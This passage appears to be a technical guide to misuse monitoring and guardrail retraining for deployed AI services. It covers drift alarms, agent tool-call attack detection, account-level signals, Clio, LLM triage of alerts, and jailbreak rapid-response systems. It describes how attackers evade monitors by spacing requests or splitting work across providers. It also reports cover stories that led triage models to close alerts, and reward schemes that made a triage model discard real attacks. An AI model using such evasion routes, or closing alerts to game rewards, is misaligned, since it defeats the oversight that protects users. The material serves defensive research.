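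A guardrail team could use this monitor to notice a new style of request before anyone has labelled it. But it would react the same way to a new customer or a school holiday. Its false-alarm guarantee also assumes that requests are independent, which isn't true in a coordinated campaign. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method designed to ignore harmless changes, but it can guarantee this only under assumptions about the shift that no method can confirm on live traffic without labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise for gradual changes. Its monitor estimates accuracy without labels and requests some labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain.

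### A nearly perfect detector that never warns

These alarms all monitor traffic over days or weeks. A guardrail that checks an answer as the model writes it faces the same problem within seconds, because it may detect harmful content only after the user has seen most of it.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied this with a different failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They gave 3,630 prompts to three open models and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every test-set answer that reached the limit. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of normal answers in a separate set would raise an alarm, then recorded whether the first alarm came before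 or after the loop began.

One of the detectors was a rule that looks only at length and flags the last token of any answer that reaches the limit. Every loop reaches the limit and few normal answers do, so the rule identifies loops almost perfectly. It also goes off only when the answer is over. The researchers compared it with probes trained to react up to 256 tokens before a loop starts:

| Model | Detector | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
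|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the start |
| Apertus 8B | Probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral 7B | Probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

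AUROC barely distinguishes the rule from the probes because it uses only the highest score in each answer, wherever that score occurs. It is also a poor way to choose between probes. Among 27 probes for Apertus, ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with ranking by how much of the text just before a loop each probe flagged (rank correlation 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Random alarms sometimes come before the loop too, so the probes' percentages should be compared with chance. Counting only the loops in which a random alarm went off, it came before the loop in 25% of cases for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The Apertus and Llama probes clearly gave some warning, while the Mistral probe gave little. The Llama probe did worse on prompts from two sources left out of training, where only 20% of its first alarms came before the loop. Some of the apparent warning may come from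 length alone, because loops on Apertus and Llama usually begin after most normal answers have ended.

### How far this carries over to guardrails

De Negri and colleagues did not test harmful content, so their percentages don't show how often a guardrail could warn of it. A harmful answer can be short, so a rule based on length would probably be useless. Some may also give no sign in advance, as seems to happen with Mistral's loops.

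Their criticism of AUROC does carry over, because it is about the measure itself and applies to any failure with a starting point. They note that an earlier study of a monitor designed to stop harmful answers reported how much of the answer the monitor read before stopping it, but not whether the harmful part had already begun. An operator who buys or builds such a guardrail should ask how often the harmful part has already begun when the guardrail stops an answer.

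*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single calibrated threshold with more complex sequential tests. The threshold raised alarms earlier in the conversation, at a similar false-alarm rate. But the researchers labelled whole conversations as safe or unsafe, so an earlier alarm may still have come after the harmful answer. In conversations where people deliberately attacked a model, every method detected fewer than 80% of the successful attacks. This is because all the methods relied on scores from the same guardrail, Llama Guard, and a better alarm rule cannot recover information missing from those scores.

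For alarms that run over weeks, the equivalent of the length rule is an alarm that waits for press reports of a jailbreak. It would identify nearly every major incident but prevent almost none of the harm. An operator can test for this problem by adapting the method of De Negri and colleagues to past incidents. The operator dates the start of each incident from stored traffic, sets the alarm level using only quiet weeks, replays the data in order, and records how much of the harm was still to come when the alarm went off. The alarm doesn't have to go off at the very start of an incident, because harm from a campaign builds up over time and an alarm in the first days can still prevent most of it.

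Few operators will have enough incidents to estimate precisely how often the alarm comes early. If it came early in four out of five incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 28% to 99%.

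## Finding attack traffic in requests, sessions and accounts

When an alarm goes off, the operator knows roughly when something changed but has to search the stored traffic to find which requests caused it. Some attacks can't be noticed by reading requests one at a time. For example, a single request for search-engine keywords is harmless, but the same request from a large group of automated accounts is probably a spam operation. The operator therefore has to search single requests, the sessions in which agents carry out tasks, accounts, and groups of accounts under common control.

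### Scoring how unusual a request is

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A request's novelty score is its mean cosine distance to the *k* nearest items in the traffic already known:

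novelty(*x*) = (1 / *k*) × Σ [1 − cos(*x*, *n*ᵢ)], summed over the *k* nearest known items *n*₁ to *n*ₖ

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the known items are A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), and *k* is 2:

| New request | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.72 | 0.052 |
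| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With *k* = 1, the second request would score only 0.2, because it is close to C. Averaging over several neighbours stops one odd item in the known traffic from making similar requests look ordinary. Averaging doesn't help if an attack template already appears 200 times in the known traffic, because the next copy will have many neighbours at almost no distance. The operator should therefore build the known set from traffic older than the suspected start of the attack. A CUSUM chart can give a rough date for that start.

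To choose a cut-off, the operator scores ordinary requests that are not in the known set and takes the 99.9th percentile, the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. In a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, this cut-off selects about 1,000 on a normal day, even if none is an attack. If it selects 1,500 a day the following week, the increase is worth investigating.

Clustering the selected requests by their embeddings saves reviewers from reading near-copies. If the 1,000 requests form 60 clusters with 150 requests left unclustered, reviewers can read three requests from each cluster and all the unclustered ones, 330 in total. They can start with clusters that are growing or that come from many accounts.

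### Unusual does not mean malicious

Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions, despite years of research. They argued that the task is fundamentally different from those where machine learning does well, because an anomaly detector has to find things it has not seen before, while classifiers are good at recognising more of what they have seen. The detector flags deviations from normal traffic, and someone still has to work out whether each one is harmful. Real traffic is so varied that most deviations are harmless.

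Tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) support the objection. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a red team's activity, signals based on novelty went off 32,000 times a day, because the red team's logins looked like the millions of times someone legitimately used a machine for the first time. In a simulated company, a combination of novelty and other signals detected 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs, but only 5% when staff also installed 300 new harmless programs a day. A general-purpose AI service may have a similar problem, because its customers constantly bring new kinds of work.

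Novelty is best used only to choose which requests people review, so that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't block a customer. A Stanford lecture that draws on the 2010 paper similarly advises narrowing the system's scope, preferring classifiers to outlier detection, and giving analysts background information that speeds up their work. The operator can check whether the novelty score is worth using by having people review, say, 300 novel requests and 300 random ones, and seeing whether they find more attacks among the novel ones.

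Novelty scores can also miss new harmful content, because its wording can be ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude ran more than 4,700 invented personas that talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like an ordinary roleplay or companion app's, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. A novelty score would probably have ranked these requests as normal. Operators therefore still need random samples of traffic that looks harmless, as well as evidence from beyond the single request.

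### Agent sessions

An agent's session contains a series of tool calls, each with a tool name, the arguments the agent sends and the response it receives. In May 2026, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* tested which of these reveal an attack. Its main dataset has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The attacks change the arguments, falsify the responses, or do both.

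The study compared metadata (the tool's name, a number derived from the arguments and the length of the response) with content features (embeddings of the arguments and responses). Some detectors were graph neural networks, which represent a session as a network of calls, linking consecutive calls and calls that pass data to each other. Others received only the average and maximum of the embeddings across the session.

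| Features | Detector | AUROC on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Content | Neural network without the graph | 0.896 |
| Content | Best graph neural network | 0.917 |
| Content | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content | Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

The content of the calls mattered far more than the links between them, so an operator whose privacy rules permit only metadata should expect poor detection of this kind of attack. The best detector in the table caught 92.7% of attacks but also flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, nearly all of its flags there would be false.

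When the training and test data shared tasks, the metadata detector's AUROC was 25.8 points higher, because the detector could learn which tools normally go with which task. A content detector of the same design gained only 10.1 points. An operator testing a session detector should therefore split the training and test data by task as well as by date.

Small changes were hard to detect even when the detector used the content. One graph network caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes an embedding. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784. The main results may also be too favourable. The benign sessions came from eight language models but the attacked ones all came from a single model, so the detector could have learned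 to recognise that model's style. The detector reads a session only after it has ended, so it can help investigate an attack but not stop it.

A tool can also do harm that never appears in its arguments or responses. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in tools that otherwise worked normally, then monitored the tools' network traffic. Their detector had an F1 score of 0.995 and a false-positive rate of 0.8%, while GPT-4.1, reading only the tools' inputs and outputs, had an F1 score of 0.023. The method added about 21% to running time. It also needs to decrypt the traffic, and wrongly flagged most benign tools when it couldn't. It cannot detect purely local actions such as deleting files.

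The F1 score may overstate the detector's performance. Yuan and colleagues had each attack send a small extra network signal to confirm that it had run, and one of their published traces contains such a signal. If these signals remained in the training data, the detector could have learned to recognise them instead of the attack.

### What an account's history adds

People who test jailbreaks tend to get many refusals. An account's refusal ratio is the share of its requests that the model refuses or the guardrail blocks. In a large service, a few refusals don't prove that an account is attacking. If the normal ratio is 1%, an account with 20 requests has about one chance in 1,000 of three or more refusals, so among a million such accounts, about 1,000 innocent ones would reach three by chance. The real number would be higher, because a nurse who asks about overdoses may get several refusals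 on the same subject.

The ratio also falls once an attacker finds a method that works, so a series of refusals followed by many answers on the same subject is a stronger sign of an attack than the ratio alone. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an AI laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which ones would make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Detecting these tests would have given early warning of that campaign.

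The operator can look for repeated variants by measuring the embedding distances between an account's requests. Many slightly different versions of one request suggest that someone is testing wordings, although a developer who runs one prompt on thousands of customer records produces a similar pattern. Refusals help distinguish the two, since the model mostly answers the developer's requests. If the attacker rewrites everything around the forbidden request each time, the distances may be large. The operator would then have to extract the forbidden request before measuring distances, as active monitoring does.

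A harmful task can also arrive as a series of harmless-looking parts. To detect it, the operator needs to add up weak evidence across an account. Canale does this for people, devices and services in a company's network with a formula called noisy-OR, which would work the same way for accounts:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Here *r* is the account's current risk and *w* is the weight of the new signal. If each signal has a weight of 0.3, the risk rises from 0.3 to 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 over four signals. With an alert level of 0.7, the fourth signal triggers an alert, although no single signal would have done so alone.

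The more common a signal is, the less weight it should get. In Canale's preferred version, *w* = *s* / (1 + *f* / 10), where *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is how many times a day that type of signal goes off. A signal with a score of 0.6 has a weight of 0.3 if it goes off 10 times a day, but 0.006 if it goes off 1,000 times. This discount cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without reducing detection.

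The risk also has to fade, or every busy account would eventually trigger an alert. In Canale's system, it halves every six hours. In a test, lengthening this half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. Because the risk fades, an attacker can escape detection by leaving several days between the parts of an attack. An attacker can also escape by sending the parts to different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use several companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company sees only part of it.

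The number of attack techniques used by an account is a poor guide to how dangerous the account is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm. The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with this score (0.27). The highest-scoring attacker, an espionage group, used 30 techniques, as did many medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in using software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

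Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. Attackers who escaped detection may differ. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but better detection may account for some of the increase.

An account can also have more than one user. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. The account's history then included both the attacks and the company's ordinary work, and the ordinary work would have lowered the account's refusal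 ratio.

### Groups of accounts

Operators can connect accounts through payment cards, email addresses, IP addresses, timing and the structure of their prompts. Suppose two accounts are each active in 20 randomly chosen minutes of the same eight-hour day. They would share 0.8 active minutes on average (20 × 20 / 480), so sharing ten would be strong evidence of a connection. But unrelated accounts can also share timing if they run automatic jobs that start on the hour, so operators need a second kind of link before they treat accounts as a group.

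Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how such links combine. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distillation (training one model on another's answers) without permission, and counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, one of the three, had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

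Anthropic's September 2026 report gives enough detail about some later campaigns to estimate how active each account was:

| Laboratory named by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |

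At about six requests a day, an account in the Moonshot network would look like an ordinary user's. A limit on each account's volume might catch the Alibaba accounts, but a limit low enough to catch Moonshot's would make the service useless for normal customers. Banning accounts one at a time also achieves little against such a network. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

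Links can connect innocent people too, for instance when thousands of students share a university's internet address. Canale's system passes 40% of a signal's weight to directly connected people, devices and services, but not through anything with more than 150 connections. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised detection from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one system.

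### Clio: clustering whole conversations

These methods need someone to decide in advance which links or signals to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system for finding patterns that nobody has specified. It works in stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user asked for.
2. The system computes embeddings of the summaries and groups similar ones.
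3. A model gives each group a title and description.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that analysts can start with broad subjects and move to narrower ones.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects to the right broad category. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that using it to analyse 100,000 conversations costs about $49. When used for general research, Clio removes private details and discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts. Anthropic turns some of these protections off for safety investigations so that authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

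Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and banned them. Clio also grouped accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual roleplay, and revealed accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Grouping by meaning can find such campaigns even when attackers vary the wording enough to evade an exact-text search.

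Clio can also reveal a guardrail's errors. Claude rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71). The exceptions included advice on résumés, programming questions about security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, which the classifiers wrongly flagged, and translations of sexually explicit text, which they often missed. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share.

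Clio does not detect rare events. One dangerous conversation among 500 harmless ones barely changes the group's average, and Tamkin and colleagues say the system is not useful for finding a single extreme case of misuse. Anthropic also doesn't ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups, since a group can contain innocent users.

### How much the threat reports prove

Companies often find attackers with outside help, using evidence that an operator would miss if it searched only its own logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam operation based in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own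 detection tools.

The reports are useful as examples of how attackers behave, but they don't show how well the companies detect attacks. OpenAI (2025) said in October that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of networks it missed. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts but doesn't say how many accounts were in either.

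Outsiders cannot check the figures, because the companies don't publish the underlying logs or enough of their methods to repeat the analysis. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses of distillation. It says that partners who observed the same activity confirmed some of its conclusions, but those partners have not published their data either. OpenAI is more cautious in places. It says it could not establish which institution ran one of the two groups it describes, and that matching images were not enough to prove a connection to an earlier operation.

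### Triage under a fixed review budget

All of these methods produce more cases than people can read, so they should compete for the same review time. Canale ranks alerts and counts the attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day. In his simulation of a large company's computer systems, simple rules detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within the limit of ten, they found none, while the best way of combining signals found 71%. When the number of users and the traffic grew tenfold, one of the leading systems found 32% of attacks within the same limit, down from 62%.

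An obvious remedy is to have a language model read the alerts and close the harmless ones. Canale tested this on a simulated two-day period with 73 attacks, of which the earlier stages had detected 39:

| Filter | Attacks still visible to analysts | Detected attacks lost | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on what it can close | 28 | 11 | 7.3 |
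| Gemini 4 | 27 | 12 | 3.3 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but Gemini 4 also discarded 31% of the detected attacks and the smaller model discarded 44%. A team that tracked only its workload and precision would have seen both improve. These numbers come from one simulation of ordinary cyberattacks, so the loss could be different for jailbreaks. But any team that lets a model close alerts without checking them risks discarding real attacks.

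Attackers can make the loss worse. Direct instructions to the filter, such as telling it to classify an alert as benign, rarely worked. Plausible cover stories, such as a note that an activity was authorised maintenance, worked more often. When an attacker could see the verdict and try again, flash-lite closed 56% of the attacks it had previously kept, and Gemini 4 closed 17%, within eight attempts.

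Canale's remedy is to apply a fixed policy before the model reads anything. Alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, along with rare and severe signals. The model can close other alerts only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated periods, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks, and the policy sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, it lost four attacks. The whole system detected 88% of the types of attack used to tune its rules but only 17% of the others, a much larger difference than the filter made.

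Training a model for triage can also go wrong if the rewards favour closing alerts. In one experiment, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, while sending it to review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher for any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts for unfamiliar attacks, compared with 36% before. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but could not confirm it.

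An operator who uses a model to filter alerts should reserve part of the review budget for a random sample of the alerts the model closes, without telling reviewers what it decided. If the model closes 100 alerts a day and reviewers read ten of them, they will have checked 300 of 3,000 after a month. If none of the 300 is an attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the attack rate, so up to about 30 of the month's closed alerts could be attacks.

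## Retraining a guardrail after a new attack

Reviewers who find an attack in stored traffic usually have only a few examples of it, and blocking those exact texts would achieve little because attackers can reword them. The operator therefore has to teach the guardrail to recognise variations nobody has sent yet, without blocking innocent requests that resemble them. The work has six steps:

1. **Confirm the attack.** Reviewers check that the examples are harmful under the current policy, and write down what the examples have in common and what falls outside the definition.
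2. **Generate variants.** A language model writes more attacks of the same kind, with different wording and different harmful requests.
3. **Add harmless look-alikes.** These have the same form or subject as the attack but an innocent purpose.
4. **Retrain.** The training data combines the new examples with those from earlier attacks.
5. **Test.** The operator measures both error rates on unseen examples of the new attack, on earlier attacks and on ordinary traffic.
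6. **Release or reject.** The new version goes live only if it meets limits that the operator set before the test.

Harmless look-alikes matter even when a team is short of time, because without them a guardrail can learn to block a style of writing instead of harmful requests. Suppose attackers start writing their requests as poems. If every poem in the training data is harmful, the guardrail can classify them all correctly by blocking every poem. Adding harmless poems to the training data forces it to judge the request in each poem, and harmless poems in the test data show whether it has learned to do so.

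Human confirmation also avoids the main danger of retraining on the detector's own labels, that missed attacks enter the training data as benign.

### Rapid Response: learning from one example

The method of generating variants from a few observed jailbreaks comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The paper tests how well a guardrail can block a whole class of jailbreaks after its operator has seen very few of them. The test covers six attack strategies, including encoding a request, hiding it inside another task, and leading up to it gradually over several messages. It also includes an altered version of each strategy, for example with misspellings or a different code, because attackers change their methods once a defence improves.

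A language model took each observed jailbreak, summarised how it worked, and wrote similar ones for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using these variants:

- Fine-tuning the input classifier on them, together with an equal number of benign prompts.
- Training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts.
- Showing the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
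- Having a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that a program can search for.
- Adding a sentence to the user's prompt that reminds the main model of its principles.

Fine-tuning the input classifier worked best. With one observed example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three main models. As a hypothetical example, if 500 of every 1,000 attacks in each group had succeeded before, about 2 of the same kinds and 32 of the altered versions would succeed afterwards.

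Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers fine-tuned only on repeated copies of the observed examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting the original and altered versions together. Using 1,000 variants per strategy lowered that to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less, and not consistently.

After training, Peng and colleagues reset the classifier's threshold to refuse the same share of prompts as before, so the improvement did not come from blocking more prompts overall. Refusals of benign prompts rose only slightly in the test. But the benign prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that this result probably comes partly from fitting the classifier to that collection. WildChat also contains ordinary conversations rather than innocent requests that resemble the six attacks, so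 the test doesn't measure how often the retrained classifier blocks such requests.

Some of the generated variants were also wrong. One was supposed to request a weapon but asked how to build a device to warn a community of an emergency. Training on harmless requests like this labeled as harmful teaches the guardrail to raise false alarms, so the variants need to be checked first.

### Why generated patterns carried over less well

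Regular expressions did nearly as well as fine-tuning on familiar attacks, reducing the attacks' success more than 15-fold after one example of each. They did much worse on the altered versions, probably because the researchers' method favored patterns tied to the wording of the examples. For each attack, a language model wrote a pattern, and a program checked that it matched the attack and did not match a fixed set of benign prompts. If the pattern failed either check, the model could try again, up to five times.

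A pattern that matches "pretend you are" will miss "pretnd you are" or the same words in French. A fine-tuned language model can still detect the attack, because it uses many features of the prompt and a misspelling changes only a few of them. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but several of their altered attacks changed spelling, language or encoding.

Patterns can also add up to many false alarms. The system blocked a prompt if any pattern matched. If 1,000 patterns each wrongly matched one benign prompt in 100,000, and no two matched the same prompt, together they would block 1% of benign traffic. Testing each pattern on a few thousand benign prompts would rarely reveal such a low rate, so the operator should measure the false-positive rate of the whole set. An advantage of patterns, however, is that people can read and edit them.

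Fast retraining helps only if the operator finds the attack before it has done serious harm. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check would identify successful jailbreaks, and they warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response is more useful when attackers need a long series of answers. Anthropic lists it as one of several safeguards for its more capable models, along with real-time classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

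### Sangfor's automated updates

Ming and colleagues describe a production system built on the same idea. SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails, updates the guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. That guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. An update starts from one of two triggers:

- **A new jailbreak technique**, which puts a familiar kind of harmful request into an unfamiliar form. Sangfor's security team collects these from customers, its own red-team exercises, research papers and online forums.
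- **A new category of harm**, in which the wording is ordinary but the guardrail has never been trained on the subject. Customers report most of these. The system also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations with high novelty scores, and the security team decides whether each cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

In either case, people confirm the threat and write a description with at least 30 examples. Three automated stages follow.

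**Generation** produces about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new attack technique, a language model works out rules for rewriting plain requests in the new form, then applies them to requests from a store of more than 100,000 covering ten categories of harm. Most of the benign examples are ordinary safe requests in the new form. For a new category of harm, the model imitates the confirmed examples while varying the topic, and every benign example is a safe request that resembles a harmful one on the same subject. The system uses three language models, partly because any one may refuse to write some of the examples.

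**Validation** checks each example's format and label. A language model judges the label using instructions written for that particular threat, because a model asked only "is this harmful?" tends to give the same answer for a betting guide and a warning about betting. The system also checks the batch as a whole. For example, the examples for a new technique must cover all ten categories of harm.

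The system then selects the examples that are hard for the current guardrail. It runs the guardrail eight times on each example and counts the example as hard if any of the eight answers is wrong or the average confidence is 80% or less. It keeps every hard example. For every 100 hard examples with a given label, it also keeps up to 50 easy ones if the guardrail already handles that label well, or 25 if it handles it badly. The easy examples help the guardrail retain what it already does correctly.

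**Routing** trains a new version and decides what to do with it, using the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data and try again |
| Anything else | Repair with reinforcement learning, then test again |

The repair stage penalises misses more than false alarms. If a threat fails twice, people take over.

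### One round from start to finish

One of the new categories was help with gambling, such as advice on how to bet in a dice game. Before the first update, the guardrail detected 42.6% of such requests in the test set and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. The security team defined a text as harmful if it promotes or assists gambling, but not if it only discusses the subject or discourages people from betting.

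Generation produced about 4,000 examples. The system classed 2,080 as hard and added 660 easy ones, for a total of 2,740. It trained a new model on these and on all the data retained from earlier rounds. On 357 harmful and 399 benign test prompts, the new version caught 353 of the harmful ones, missed 4, and wrongly flagged 6 of the benign ones. These counts follow from the published rates. Its F1 score was:

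F1 = 2 × 353 / (2 × 353 + 6 + 4) = 98.6%

That is above 95. The system then compared the new version with the previous one on the three threats from earlier rounds. Two scores rose slightly and the third fell from 95.6 to 95.2, a drop well within the 5-point limit, so the new version qualified for release without the repair stage.

Ming and colleagues also trained versions on other selections from the same batch:

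| Examples used from the batch | Number | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Hard ones, with the two rates for easy ones swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Sangfor's selection | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |

Training only on the guardrail's mistakes was clearly worse. The advantage of Sangfor's selection over the whole batch is much less certain, because it amounts to only seven more attacks caught and two fewer false alarms. The two methods had nearly the same F1 score in the round on role-play jailbreaks. The selection mainly keeps the training data smaller, which saves computation in every later round.

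### How much time the automation saves

A round took about 16 hours: two for people to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, five for generation, three for validation and six for training. The repair stage added about eight hours in the two rounds that needed it. Sangfor's security team previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat, labelling data and retraining several times, and could handle three or four threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the automated system closed 14 of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-writing models handled poorly.

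Those 16 hours exclude the time it takes to notice the attack and, apparently, the release review. Both can matter more than the retraining. In the hypothetical five-week campaign of 1,000 attacks, if the alarm came at the end of week four, shortening the repair from a week to a day would prevent about 214 attacks. Raising the alarm two weeks earlier would prevent 750, even if the repair still took a week.

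### Old threats stayed fixed, but new ones still got through

The F1 scores of successive versions show what retraining did to other threats. Each version from 1 to 6 added the threat in the corresponding column, from left to right:

| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
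| 1 | **96.7** | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 96.1 | **99.0** | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | **99.2** | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | **98.6** | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | **98.4** | 68.7 |
| 6 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | **97.0** |

The scores below the bold ones show almost no forgetting. Sangfor trains each version from the same starting model on all the retained data, so the training data always includes examples of old threats. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) found something similar for detectors of network attacks. Only one of the methods it compared learned new attacks without forgetting old ones, and that method replayed a balanced store of old examples.

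The scores above the bold ones show little improvement. Five rounds of retraining raised the score on mathematical notation from 58.0 to 68.7, and the round aimed at that attack then raised it to 97.0. Retraining on one attack therefore gave only modest protection against the next. This is compatible with Rapid Response's good results on altered attacks, because those attacks were variations of strategies already in the training data.

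The repair stage may reduce protection against future attacks. In the fifth round, it improved the scores on all five threats learned so far but lowered the score on mathematical notation, which the guardrail had not yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7. This is a single case, but it is a reason to include in the test some attacks deliberately left out of the training data.

### AdaptiveGuard and the trigger that stayed silent

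*AdaptiveGuard* describes a system that automatically finds new attacks and immediately learns from them. Its guardrail is based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. To detect unusual prompts, it measures how far the model's internal representation of a prompt lies from those of typical safe and unsafe training prompts. The system updates the guardrail only if the prompt lies further out than 99% of the training prompts.

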